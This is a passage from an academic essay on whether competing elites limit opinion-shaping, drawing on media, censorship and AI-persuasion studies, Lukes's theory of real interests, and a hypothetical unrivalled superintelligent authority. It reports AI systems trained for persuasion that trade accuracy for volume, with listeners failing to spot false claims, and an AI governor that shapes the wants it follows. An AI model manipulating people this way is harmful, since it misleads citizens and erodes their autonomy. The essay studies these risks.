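Their case also depends on circumstances. Slaves could talk out of earshot, medieval lords couldn't reach every village with a message, and factory owners needed workers. None of these protections came from competing elites, so all of them could survive the loss of a country's opposition parties and newspapers. Opinion might then stay fairly independent, as it did in many slave quarters. But past rulers left these protections in place largely because they could not remove them or would have lost too much by doing so. Whether a superintelligent authority would face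 the same limits depends on what it could do, and the history of slavery and serfdom is a poor guide to that.

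## Do rival voices limit shaping? The evidence

Pluralists, radicals and sceptics disagree about what happens when a voice joins or leaves a debate, and researchers have partly tested their predictions. Pluralists expect a message to move opinion when people hear it alone, and much less when an equally forceful opponent answers it. Radicals can accept this for issues that divide elites. Where elites agree, radicals expect opinion to drift towards the shared view, probably furthest among the people who hear most from elites. Mercier and the other sceptics expect small effects either way, because they think people reject most of what clashes with their existing beliefs.

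Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported in 2020 that political advertisements had small effects in 59 randomised experiments, whatever the context, message, sender or receiver. This finding fits both views, since a sceptic will conclude that voters are hard to persuade, while a pluralist can answer that American voters have already heard so much from both sides that one more advertisement adds little. Studies in which the sources change are more useful, whether because leaders who used to agree fall out, viewers switch channels, or people under censorship get access to foreign news.

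### Vietnam: leaders who agreed, then split

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of how elites lead public opinion. In his model, people who follow politics closely receive more messages from elites than others do. They accept a message unless they notice that it conflicts with their values or their party, and they usually notice because a leader they trust has said so. When a pollster calls, they answer from whichever accepted arguments come to mind. Someone who has accepted eight arguments for a war and none against it will almost always say she supports it, even if she generally dislikes the use of force.

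In *Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Caughey (2013) gives two predictions that follow from this. If elites agree, support for their position should rise with political awareness throughout the public, which Zaller called the mainstream effect. If they disagree, the most aware people should be the furthest apart, which he called the polarization effect. American opinion on Vietnam fits both predictions. In 1964, when few leaders opposed the war, support for it rose with awareness among both hawks and doves. By 1970 leaders had split, and the most aware hawks and doves were far apart.

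The 1964 pattern is some of the radicals' best evidence. When hardly any leader objected to the war, doves who followed politics closely were more likely to support it than doves who paid little attention, so attention did not protect them from leaders' influence. This also counts against Lindblom's hope that a small attentive minority might keep elites in check. The 1970 pattern favours the pluralists, because attentive doves turned against the war once some leaders had. These doves may only have been following different leaders, but pluralists claimed little more than that citizens could choose among leaders.

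The war also changed between those years, and doves may have reacted to the casualties and the draft rather than to what politicians said about them. The timing doesn't settle this, because opinion among doves shifted at some point between 1964 and the end of 1966, and Senator Fulbright held his critical hearings only in 1966. Some doves may therefore have changed their views before any prominent leader did.

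Adam Berinsky's research on later wars suggests that people can sometimes resist persuasion without hearing an opposing message. In Caughey's summary, citizens can tell which side to take from who is speaking. Many Democrats could infer from George W. Bush's support for the Iraq War that they should oppose it, even if their own leaders had not made the case against it. This kind of resistance requires less from a rival than the pluralists supposed, but it still requires opposing sides. Democrats distrusted Bush because they already knew he belonged to the other party.

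### What Zaller left out

Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) thought his book had exaggerated the importance of the opinions that elites can shape. He considered the evidence of elite influence stronger than ever, but he was troubled by Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues and then give those positions little weight when they vote. If Lenz is right, surveys overstate how far leaders have shaped what people want.

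Zaller also listed opinions that leaders had often found too hard to change, including racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. In 1963 President Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls did not show that they felt so strongly. Politicians who guess at such opinions and adjust to them are following the public, even when a later survey seems to show that they led it.

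This is a real concession to the sceptics, but two items on the list, fear of communism and hatred of taxes, are close to what Lindblom thought business and its allies had taught for decades. Surveys a few years apart can show that today's leaders cannot shift an opinion, but not where it came from. An opinion that earlier elites instilled in childhood would look just as hard to shift.

In Zaller's 2008 data, among the quarter of registered voters who knew most about politics, 84 per cent of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27 per cent of the others in that group. Zaller saw no logical connection between the two issues and suspected that people had taken both positions from the same party leaders. He admitted that a single survey could not rule out that people had reasoned their way to each position separately. If his suspicion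 is right, competition between two parties stops either one from shaping everyone's opinions, but each still shapes its own supporters' opinions on a wide range of issues.

*What Moves Public Opinion?*, an older study of American television news by Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, bears on Lindblom's claim that most of the business message reaches people indirectly. It found that the content of network news accounted for much of the change in the public's policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators moved opinion very strongly toward their own positions, an effect the researchers thought might reflect a consensus among elites. Special interest groups tended to push opinion away from their own side. So a business lobby may well lose ground when it argues openly for itself, and a commentator whom viewers regard as neutral would be far better at spreading its message.

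### Opposed arguments in experiments

Unlike a survey, an experiment can control what people hear. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked participants about a plan to limit urban growth or about a hate group's request to hold a rally, and varied which arguments each person read. For the rally, one argument stressed free speech and another stressed public safety. They had tested beforehand which arguments people found strong.

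A strong argument moved opinion when participants read it alone. When they read two strong arguments on opposite sides, the effects largely cancelled out, and opinion stayed close to that of people who had read neither. The pluralists described much the same cancelling mechanism. A strong argument also beat a weak one, even when participants saw the weak one repeatedly. In a later study, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by an interval. By the time the second message came, the first no longer affected many participants, and they followed the one they had read last. Competition therefore protects people less when the two sides take turns than when they speak together.

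These experiments don't test the radicals' main point, because the researchers supplied the argument for each side. What counts as a strong argument also depends on what people already believe. If years of one-sided messages have made an argument for public ownership sound eccentric, it will persuade few people even when both sides get an equal hearing.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own sources. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, the conservative American channel, and almost no CNN, its more liberal competitor. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that the sample was roughly 800 people, 92 per cent of whom were Republicans, and that participants said they watched about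 14 hours of Fox a week. In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. These viewers took regular quizzes to confirm that they were watching, and on average answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

After about four weeks their beliefs about current events had changed considerably. CJR reports that they were 10 percentage points less likely than the others to think Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot, and 13 points less likely to expect many more such shootings by Black Lives Matter activists if Biden won. In Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* interview, the two researchers say that ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer and that they saw no effect on how people voted. Party loyalty and attitudes on race, climate change and policing didn't change either.

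Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what each channel left out. CNN gave far more time to Trump's failures over Covid-19, while Fox covered the Abraham Accords, his diplomatic success in the Middle East, about fifteen times as much as CNN did. Viewers of CNN also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. This is the exposure mechanism from the pluralist account, and it worked on viewers who had spent years hearing Trump attack CNN, whom a sceptic would have expected to dismiss nearly everything they heard.

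The study also shows why competition often fails to have this effect. Fox and CNN had been rivals for more than two decades, yet the Fox viewers had heard almost nothing from CNN until they were paid to watch it, and they went back to Fox when the payments stopped. "Partisan media exercises real power," Broockman said, according to PolitiFact, partly because its consumers don't want to watch the alternatives. Rival messages can cancel each other out for people who hear both sides, but many citizens may hear only one side even when channels compete fiercely.

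### Beijing students with access to foreign news

Broockman and Kalla borrowed their design from an experiment in China, where the state blocks most of the competition. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Their 2018 draft gives the number of students as 1,800, and a later Stanford summary puts it at about 1,400. Some students also received four months of encouragement, first newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small cash prizes.

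Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and hardly any of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Encouragement made a large difference. The Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that the encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week. American subscribers average 12.9 minutes on the paper's site. The students kept reading after the prizes ended, and by Chen and Yang's count about 23 per cent of them paid to keep their access.

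Their political views also changed. They reported 21.3 per cent less trust in the government than students who had not seen the uncensored sites, and rated its political performance 1.31 points lower on a ten-point scale. They were also more likely to want changes to China's institutions and to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to protest. Across all outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. That is a noticeable change for a few minutes' reading a week, though most students stayed closer to where they began than to the other end of the distribution.

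The finding about demand matters most for the dispute over rivals, because a rival that people don't want to hear will do little to limit anyone's power over their opinions. Chen and Yang argue that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, which resembles Lukes's idea that people may have no grievance because they don't know what they are missing. But plenty of students in free countries also ignore foreign news, so censorship may not have caused all of the indifference. The best evidence that it caused some is that four months of encouragement had a lasting effect.

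Chen and Yang also estimated that a student whose roommate actively read foreign news was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event the roommate had learned of. That is too small an effect for news to spread widely from a few readers. In their model, censorship would survive if many more students got access without encouragement, but if every student got access and encouragement, enough would read foreign news to inform the whole student population. By this estimate, a monopoly on news can be stable, but only while few people look elsewhere.

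New sources of information do not always weaken the influence of an established one. Chen and Yang cite Huang and Yeh's finding that selected foreign articles about other societies may, in the short run, improve Chinese readers' opinion of China.

### Textbooks and forty years of one government

A state can also shape opinion directly, by deciding what schools teach. China introduced new textbooks in different provinces at different times between 2004 and 2010, so students of nearly the same age learned from different books depending on where they lived. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) identified the reform's aims from government documents, then surveyed students taught under the old or new curriculum. The reform often changed attitudes in the direction the government wanted, but the evidence on behaviour was mixed.

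VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the new textbooks moved students' views of democracy in China by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If views are roughly normally distributed, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Having parents in the Communist Party made less than half as much difference. The researchers thought the textbooks' effect might be close to the most a state can achieve, because the Chinese state is unusually effective and the students they surveyed had won places at Peking University by mastering their textbooks.

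A quarter of a standard deviation is far from total control, but the experiment compared one government curriculum with another, so it measured only the effect of some changes to the books, not of what the two versions shared. It also concerned how a country should be governed, which is closer to Lindblom's grand issues than anything Chong and Druckman tested.

Divided Germany comes closest to a test on the grand issues, because from 1945 to 1990 one nation lived under two economic systems. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, with the largest difference among older people. They expected the gap to take one to two generations to close. It remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. Parents appeared to be passing their views on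 to children who had never lived under communism.

Some of this gap has other explanations. East Germans were poorer and had more to gain from redistribution. Millions left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked state control were presumably more likely to go. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes the researchers as suggesting that "heavy state intervention and indoctrination" taught people to see the state as essential. But the comparison cannot separate the effects of what the government said from the effects of what it did. People who had grown up with guaranteed jobs may have valued them from experience.

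Still, the result supports the radicals in one respect. The data show only that people who lived under different systems came to want different things, not that West German opinion was the normal case and East German opinion the product of a regime. West Germany had free elections, strong unions and a competitive press, and its citizens, too, broadly came to want the kind of economy they had. Lindblom would expect this, but we would also expect it if West Germans had compared the two economies and preferred their own, which they were in a good position to do.

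### How persuasive AI has become

AI chatbots can answer each listener's objections separately, which removes one of Mercier's main obstacles to mass persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models had less effect. The training and instructions worked by getting models to produce more information, and wherever they increased persuasiveness they also reduced accuracy.

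Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

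| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two studies, the researchers estimated individual results for 275 people, and none of them did better than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

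The advantage seems to come from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasive impact very closely (an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). Between 12 and 37 claims, each doubling in the number of claims was associated with roughly two and a half more points of persuasive impact.

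Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the claims they heard were false (a correlation of 0.05). This fits poorly with Mercier's view that people are good at checking what they hear. But the conversations were about national policy, where Schumpeter thought people had least to check a claim against, and little depended on getting the answer right. The result also makes an opponent more valuable, because listeners who can't spot a false claim need someone else to point it out.

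### What was left months later

The sceptics' best evidence from these experiments is that the effects faded quickly. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

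A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though a lasting shift of nearly two points from a quarter of an hour could still decide a close election. The follow-up does not explain why the effect faded. People may have forgotten the arguments, or newspapers, friends and politicians may have drawn them back over those months. In the second case, rival voices caused part of the fading, and the effect would last longer without them. The experiment also did not test weekly conversations between the same AI and the same person, which Hackenburg and colleagues name as a question for further research. China's textbooks and divided Germany suggest that repetition over years has a much larger lasting effect than one conversation.

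Political behaviour also matters, not only attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour. But shifts in attitude and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions best are less effective at getting people to act. This fits Lenz's finding that people can adopt a position without basing their vote on it.

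Warning people about AI persuasion helps somewhat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 60 policy questions on which AI had already proved persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every question, by an estimated two points or more, while a simple label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from brief training. Neither measure needs a rival persuader, but someone has to be willing to issue the warning, and an unchecked persuader might not be.

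### If both sides use AI

None of these experiments had a second AI argue the other side to the same person, which would be the most direct test of the pluralist prediction. If Chong and Druckman's results carry over, two equally capable systems should largely cancel each other's effects. A human opponent probably would not cancel an AI's effect. If the effects simply subtracted, an elite debater who answered an AI would still leave opinion shifted between four and five points toward the AI's side, and eight hours of coaching did not significantly improve the debaters. On this evidence, humans can currently rival an AI's influence in text conversations only if something slows the AI down.

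Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to the best available AI systems would not make a contest between two campaigns neutral, because the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems will argue for. Power would then move from the campaigns to their suppliers. The researchers also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, and people learn more from AI than from the selective advocacy it replaces.

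The suppliers' power would matter most on the questions where the radicals have always said competition fails. Suppose every leading model produces good arguments for higher or lower taxes but none for abolishing private ownership of large companies. Voters would hear an excellent debate about tax but no challenge to the assumption that large companies should be privately owned, as Lindblom described. This could happen without any agreement among the suppliers, because each might avoid the subject for its own commercial reasons.

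### Which prediction holds on which issues

The pluralists were right that opposing messages limit each other on issues that divide elites. But they overestimated how often this happens, because people must hear both sides at about the same time and with similar force. Fox viewers could have changed the channel at any time, but they didn't hear both sides in this way.

When leaders agree, public opinion tends to move toward their view, as the radicals expect, and Vietnam in 1964 suggests that the best-informed people may move furthest. But Vietnam was a foreign war, which few Americans could judge for themselves, and most of the other evidence comes from dictatorships. Nobody has run a comparable test of Lindblom's central claim, that elites in a democracy produce the public's acceptance of private enterprise. Most opinion research, like Smith's study of business in Congress, starts from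 questions that somebody has already raised. The closest case is West Germany, which is consistent with Lindblom's claim but doesn't confirm it.

The sceptics are right that brief persuasion has little lasting effect and that long-held attitudes are hard to change. Watching CNN for a month changed what Fox viewers believed about the news but not their views on race and policing, and most of the effect of a conversation with an AI faded within months. The sceptics' prediction is less accurate for influences that start in childhood or continue for years, which have moderate effects that fade slowly.

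A superintelligent authority would be far more capable than the persuaders in these studies. The AI systems in the 2026 study were a few points better than champion debaters at one text conversation with a stranger. The relation between the number of claims and persuasion held up to about 37 claims, and nobody knows whether it continues beyond that, since a person can read only so much in 14 minutes. A more capable system might reach the limit of what people can absorb and gain little more, or it might find methods that do not depend on the number of claims, and the results are consistent with both.

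Every population in these studies had access to more than one source, which is a further limitation that better methods would not remove. Students in Beijing could buy software to get round the censors, and most East Germans could pick up West German television. Researchers have measured the effects of adding or replacing a source in such settings, but they have never observed a large population in which only one source could effectively shape opinion for a generation, and no ethics committee would approve creating one.

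## Can shaped wants be told from a person's own?

Experiments can show that a news channel or a textbook changed people's opinions, but not that the new opinions are any less their own than the old ones, since outside influences shaped those too. Lukes accepts that people owe much of what they believe to their upbringing. He quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that people generally like the foods they ate as children, and that calling this domination by their culture would make the word useless. Lukes, Lindblom and Gramsci nevertheless claim that the powerful impose some wants on people. Anyone who claims this needs a standard for telling those wants from the ones people pick up in ordinary life.

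Some liberals see no need to tell the two apart. For the economist Friedrich Hayek, people are free unless someone else arbitrarily coerces them, however they came by their wants. Lukes answers that freedom also depends on how far people control their own choices. A woman raised in a cult may do what she wants all day and still want only what its leader taught her to want. But the cult is an easy case, because everyone else lives outside it and can see what people want without that leader.

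### Choosing independently of A

In 1974 Lukes proposed that when A has power over B, B, not A, identifies B's real interests, "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy" and, in particular, independently of A's power. The autonomy is relative because nobody chooses free of all influence, but B must be independent enough of A for the choice to count as B's own. Lukes's only example of such conditions was democratic participation. Lindblom would hardly accept that example, since he thought voters in democracies had learned to ask for what elites wished to give.

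Lukes introduced the standard when he asked whether A could exercise power over B in B's own real interests. Suppose A overrules B today, and B will later agree that A was right. On one view, A's power over B is temporary and ends once B recognises her real interests. On another, B has a real interest in her own autonomy, so A cannot serve her interests by overruling her. The second view attracted Lukes, but it would count most influence as power. He leaned towards the first, although he saw that it could seem to give tyrants a "paternalist licence". As a safeguard, he required evidence of what B wants when she is independent of A, so approval she gives while A still controls what she hears doesn't count. By this rule, the subjects of the temporary dictatorship that Riley finds in Gramsci could not vindicate it until it had ended.

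Lukes's standard improves on an older Marxist method. In 1923 the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács attributed to the working class whatever consciousness was rational for its position in production, and he wrote that this was neither the sum nor the average of what individual workers thought. No worker could therefore prove him wrong by disagreeing, whereas under Lukes's standard B's disagreement can settle the matter if she is independent enough when she disagrees.

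The standard is less clear when A persuades B with good reasons. A has caused B to think something she otherwise wouldn't have, but B has accepted the reasons for herself. Lukes was inclined to say both that this is power and that it isn't, and he saw no way to resolve the conflict. This leaves a large gap in the standard, because textbooks, news programmes and chatbots mostly change people's minds by giving them reasons, some good and some bad.

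### When control weakens or a way out opens

Lukes took the idea of studying periods when control weakens partly from Gramsci, who wrote that a church keeps its followers by tirelessly repeating the same arguments and maintaining a hierarchy of intellectuals to defend them. Gramsci thought that when force broke the church's contact with its followers, as in the French Revolution, its losses were "incalculable". If people lose their faith when the preaching stops, the preaching was probably sustaining it. But the revolutionaries replaced the church's power with their own. They closed churches and persecuted priests, so a villager who stopped going to Mass in 1793 may simply have been afraid. Many worshippers returned after Napoleon made peace with the Pope in 1801.

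Lukes's modern example is Czechoslovakia in 1968, when a reforming government stopped censoring the press. People spoke and organised openly until Soviet-led troops invaded that August. Lukes mentions the case only in passing, and it doesn't show whether people had discovered new wants or could at last express old ones. How quickly opinion changes may help to distinguish the two. People who demand something within days of censorship ending probably wanted it already. If their views change slowly over many years, as in eastern Germany after 1990, the old regime is more likely to have shaped what they wanted.

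Lukes cites a study of an Indian village in which respect for age, family status and the cohesion of castes all declined over five successive council elections. The decline fits his claim that power had sustained deference, but elections also brought in politicians with their own reasons to appeal to lower-caste voters.

The mass conversions of Untouchables also leave open when people's wants had changed. Twenty years before he led the conversion to Buddhism, B. R. Ambedkar had said that a religion that refused his people water and entry to its temples did not deserve the name. He plainly had his grievance long before he left, but his followers may have either shared it already or acquired it from him. Lukes adds in a note that caste divisions persisted among Indian Christians and Muslims. Converts may have kept believing in caste after leaving the religion that taught it, which would suggest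 that the religion had shaped them deeply, or their neighbours may have kept treating them as Untouchables whatever they believed.

Comparing people with similar people elsewhere, as in Gary and East Chicago, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on an upheaval. But it requires a similar place where A has less power.

### The widows of Singur

Lukes takes from Sen a 1944 survey in which Bengali widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did. The survey took place in Singur, West Bengal, and Lal and Seal (1949) published it as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) describes it as India's first public health survey. Its percentages come from a single rural area, which limits how much the comparison can prove.

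The figures also look different when illness is separated from indifferent health. If the 45.6 per cent of widowers in indifferent health were part of the combined 48.5 per cent, only 2.9 per cent of widowers called themselves ill, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, and almost the entire gap came from the vaguer category. This supports Sen to some extent, because low expectations can more easily affect a vague judgement. But not one widow reported indifferent health, which looks more like a rule about what widows may say than a feeling each of them had. Lukes acknowledges in a note that the widows may have been following a norm that women do not complain, in which case they had adapted their behaviour and not their wants.

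The widowers were also an unusual group. In *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, Jensen cites 1999 figures showing that about 55 per cent of Indian women aged sixty and over were widowed, compared with 15 per cent of men. Husbands were six years older than their wives on average, and widowed men remarried more often than widowed women. If this was also true in 1944, many of the men who remained widowers may have been too old, poor or sick to find another wife, and their complaints may have been accurate.

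Sen extended his argument to whole populations in the *BMJ*. He pointed out that, judged by self-reported illness, the United States would be less healthy than the Indian state of Kerala, and Kerala less healthy than Bihar, where medical services were poor. He concluded that relying on people's own view of their health can be extremely misleading.

Later research gives this idea mixed support. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, used Indian national surveys from 1995 to 2004. If disadvantage stopped people from noticing illness, those with no education should have reported less of it, but on all four measures they reported more than the most educated. This counts against any general rule that deprived people think they are well, though those with no education may still have had more illness than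 they reported.

Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, described the same states of health to 2,311 adults in five Indian states and asked how much of a ten-year life they would give up to have perfect health instead. Answers varied with age, religion, home state and existing ailments, among other things, but the researchers concluded that differences in how people value health could not explain the inequalities in self-reported illness. However, the study measured how people rate imagined illnesses, which is different from whether they notice their own.

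The most direct check is to compare what people say about their health with a medical examination. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this for hypertension and lung disease and found that self-reports substantially understated both. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of the people who didn't report it had probably never been diagnosed, which is different from being resigned to an illness.

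The 1944 survey is therefore good evidence that what people say about their condition can be inaccurate, but weak evidence that the widows had come to want less. Health is also easier to assess than wants, since a doctor can check a patient's opinion against a blood-pressure reading, whereas no comparable instrument can show what someone would otherwise have wanted.

### How much independence, and from whom?

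In 1981 Ted Benton questioned whether B identifies B's own interests at all. The observer has to judge how B would feel under conditions that don't exist and may never exist. Benton argued that this assigns interests to B from outside, however good the observer's intentions. The same objection applies to any appeal to idealised choosers, including in designs for AI that follows what people would want after ideal reflection.

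Benton also asked how anyone would know when A had withdrawn enough power for B's wishes to count. Lukes never set a threshold, but a researcher may not need one to find out whether A affects what people want. If people who hear less from A consistently want different things from otherwise similar people who hear more, A's influence is a plausible cause, even if none of them is free of it. This comparison can't show what they would want if they had never heard from A.

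A third party, C, may be influencing B while A is absent. Lukes discusses Martha Nussbaum's account of women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped approving of traditions of deference they had once thought good. He finds this compelling if one can show that nobody else was putting pressure on the women. But the group itself may well have done so, since people who organise such groups usually have views about how women should live. The evidence would be stronger if women who took city jobs, went to secondary school or moved abroad also gave up these traditions. Because these women would have come under different influences, it would be less likely that any one influence had simply replaced the husband's. A researcher can therefore learn from comparing rival influences even when none of them is neutral.

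Benton's remaining question was why independence from A should have this special status. An observer could equally ask what B would want if she were better informed, or calmer, or had tried the alternatives. The political theorist William Connolly, for example, defined one policy as more in a person's interest than another if she would choose its results after experiencing the results of both. Lukes's condition is a good test of whether A shaped a want, but a much weaker test of whether the want is good for B. He gives the example of fundamentalist Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe that accepting it would damn them. If they would accept the treatment after leaving their church, the church had probably led them to refuse it, but that would not settle whether their real interest lay in survival or in keeping faith with God.

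Alan Bradshaw complained in 1976 that Lukes's reasoning leads towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena", because removing everything that has influenced B leaves no society in which she could want anything. Benton similarly argued that if B had grown up under completely different institutions, it is hard to see why the person with those hypothetical wants would still be B, or why her wants should matter to the actual B.

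These objections have little force where A is a single company or church. East Chicago was not a barren arena, and a steelworker who moved there from Gary would have remained the same person. The objections are much more serious for Gramsci, who thought hegemony worked through schools, churches, newspapers and the organisation of production. Removing all of that would leave very little of the original society or the original B.

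### Are people dupes?

In 1997, the political scientist Colin Hay called the idea behind false consciousness "deeply condescending". He wrote that it treats ordinary people as ideological dupes whose genuine interests an academic can discern from an ivory tower.

Lukes replies that any claim about the third dimension of power has to be made from outside the viewpoint of the people subject to that power, because the claim concerns interests they do not recognise. He blames the condescension on the dogmatism of Marxist thinkers and party secretaries. He would keep the term "false consciousness" but use it for the results of a power to mislead through lies, censorship or the encouragement of faulty reasoning. He also insists that recognising such power doesn't give anyone the right to rule on other people's behalf.

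This makes the idea easier to test when a want rests on a factual belief. If miners don't want masks because the company told them that coal dust is harmless, a doctor can check that claim by examining their lungs, and nobody has to imagine what the miners would want if they had grown up without the company. But many wants don't rest on a false belief. A man who thinks large fortunes are fair, for example, may have all his facts right.

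Hay's complaint also points to a problem that an academic faces however respectful she is. She usually grew up in the same country as the people she is describing, read the same newspapers and went to the same kind of school. If these shaped everyone else, she has to explain how she escaped. Lindblom thought nobody had escaped entirely. Her confidence that other people's wants are artificial is therefore poor evidence that they are, unless she can point to something outside her own judgement.

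### Capabilities instead of choices

In 2005 Lukes gave up the idea of a single set of real interests. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on the purpose, framework and methods of the explanation, all of which the researcher has to justify. A researcher who explains class compromise as Przeworski did will mean material interests, while one who studies choice under constraint may mean what people would choose if they had more options.

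Lukes's most substantial candidate is Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities approach. A capability is something a person is really able to do or be. One of Sen's examples is being able to appear in public without shame. Nussbaum thinks people from very different cultures can agree on which capabilities a fully human life requires, and she gives particular importance to shaping one's own life through reason and in cooperation with others. She therefore judges the seclusion of women in parts of northern India incompatible with such a life. A woman who has no property rights and expects a beating if she looks for work may say that she endorses traditions of modesty, but Nussbaum doubts that her endorsement should settle the question.

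This answer avoids most of Benton's questions because it no longer depends on what B would choose. An observer doesn't have to imagine a different society to find out whether women can leave the house, own property or learn a skilled trade.

But it gives up the most attractive feature of the 1974 standard, that B decided what was in B's interests. The observer now chooses the framework, so two observers with different frameworks may disagree about whether an employer dominates the same contented worker. Lukes accepts this and denies that any set of interests could settle such disputes for good.

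People's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do, also don't show where their wants came from. A woman with every opportunity may want only what her church taught her to want, while a secluded woman may have thought hard about her life and decided to keep it. Nussbaum could reply that reasoning for oneself is one of the capabilities. But judging whether a person has it requires deciding whether she thinks independently enough of the people around her, which is the question of relative autonomy again. The approach is also little help with Lindblom's grand issues, since defenders of private and of public ownership can both claim that their system leaves people able to do more.

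### What a comparison needs

Lukes's original standard can still help to show that A shaped what B wants, though not what is good for B, which is a narrower use than he intended. A researcher can compare B with herself before A's influence began or after it weakened, or with similar people who live elsewhere or have escaped. Without someone whom A has influenced less, the researcher can still describe how A teaches, rewards and punishes, but can't measure how much difference this makes.

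John Stuart Mill reached this limit in *The Subjection of Women*. He explained how men trained women to submit, but he wrote that people could have had positive knowledge of the natural differences between the sexes only if there had been a society in which men did not control women. He knew of no such society, and he thought it presumptuous for anyone to say what women were or could be by nature.

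## What would change under a superintelligent authority without rivals

If a single AI governed everyone, and nobody else could influence people's views nearly as much, the whole population would be in the position of Mill's Victorian women, with no freer society for comparison. This matters most if the AI takes its aims from what people want, because it would then be influencing the opinions it was built to follow.

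### An AI that asks what people would want

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed the best-known design of this kind. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to apply the same reasoning to everyone alive. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. It would also predict how people would influence one another, because nobody forms their opinions in isolation.

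Yudkowsky wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone else. If they gave the AI ten commandments, their mistakes would be permanent. His design was only a starting point, an AI that would work out what people want and could find that they want a different system or no such AI at all. He thought this would keep humankind in charge of its own destiny.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure to find its goal instead of the goal itself. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as an early version of this, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent end point, and it plans for many actors with many goals instead of one superintelligence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and denies that people's moralities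 rest on a shared human core. If that is right, there may be no common answer to discover, and the AI might itself have produced any agreement people reached under its guidance. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this, since he wanted the AI to leave options open and wait where humanity's choices were still unpredictable.

### How the AI would influence its own instructions

Yudkowsky's AI would begin with people as they are before it has influenced them. But an AI that governed for decades would have to keep asking, since people die, circumstances change and new questions come up. It would repeat four steps:

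1. The AI informs people about a question.
2. People think about it and discuss it.
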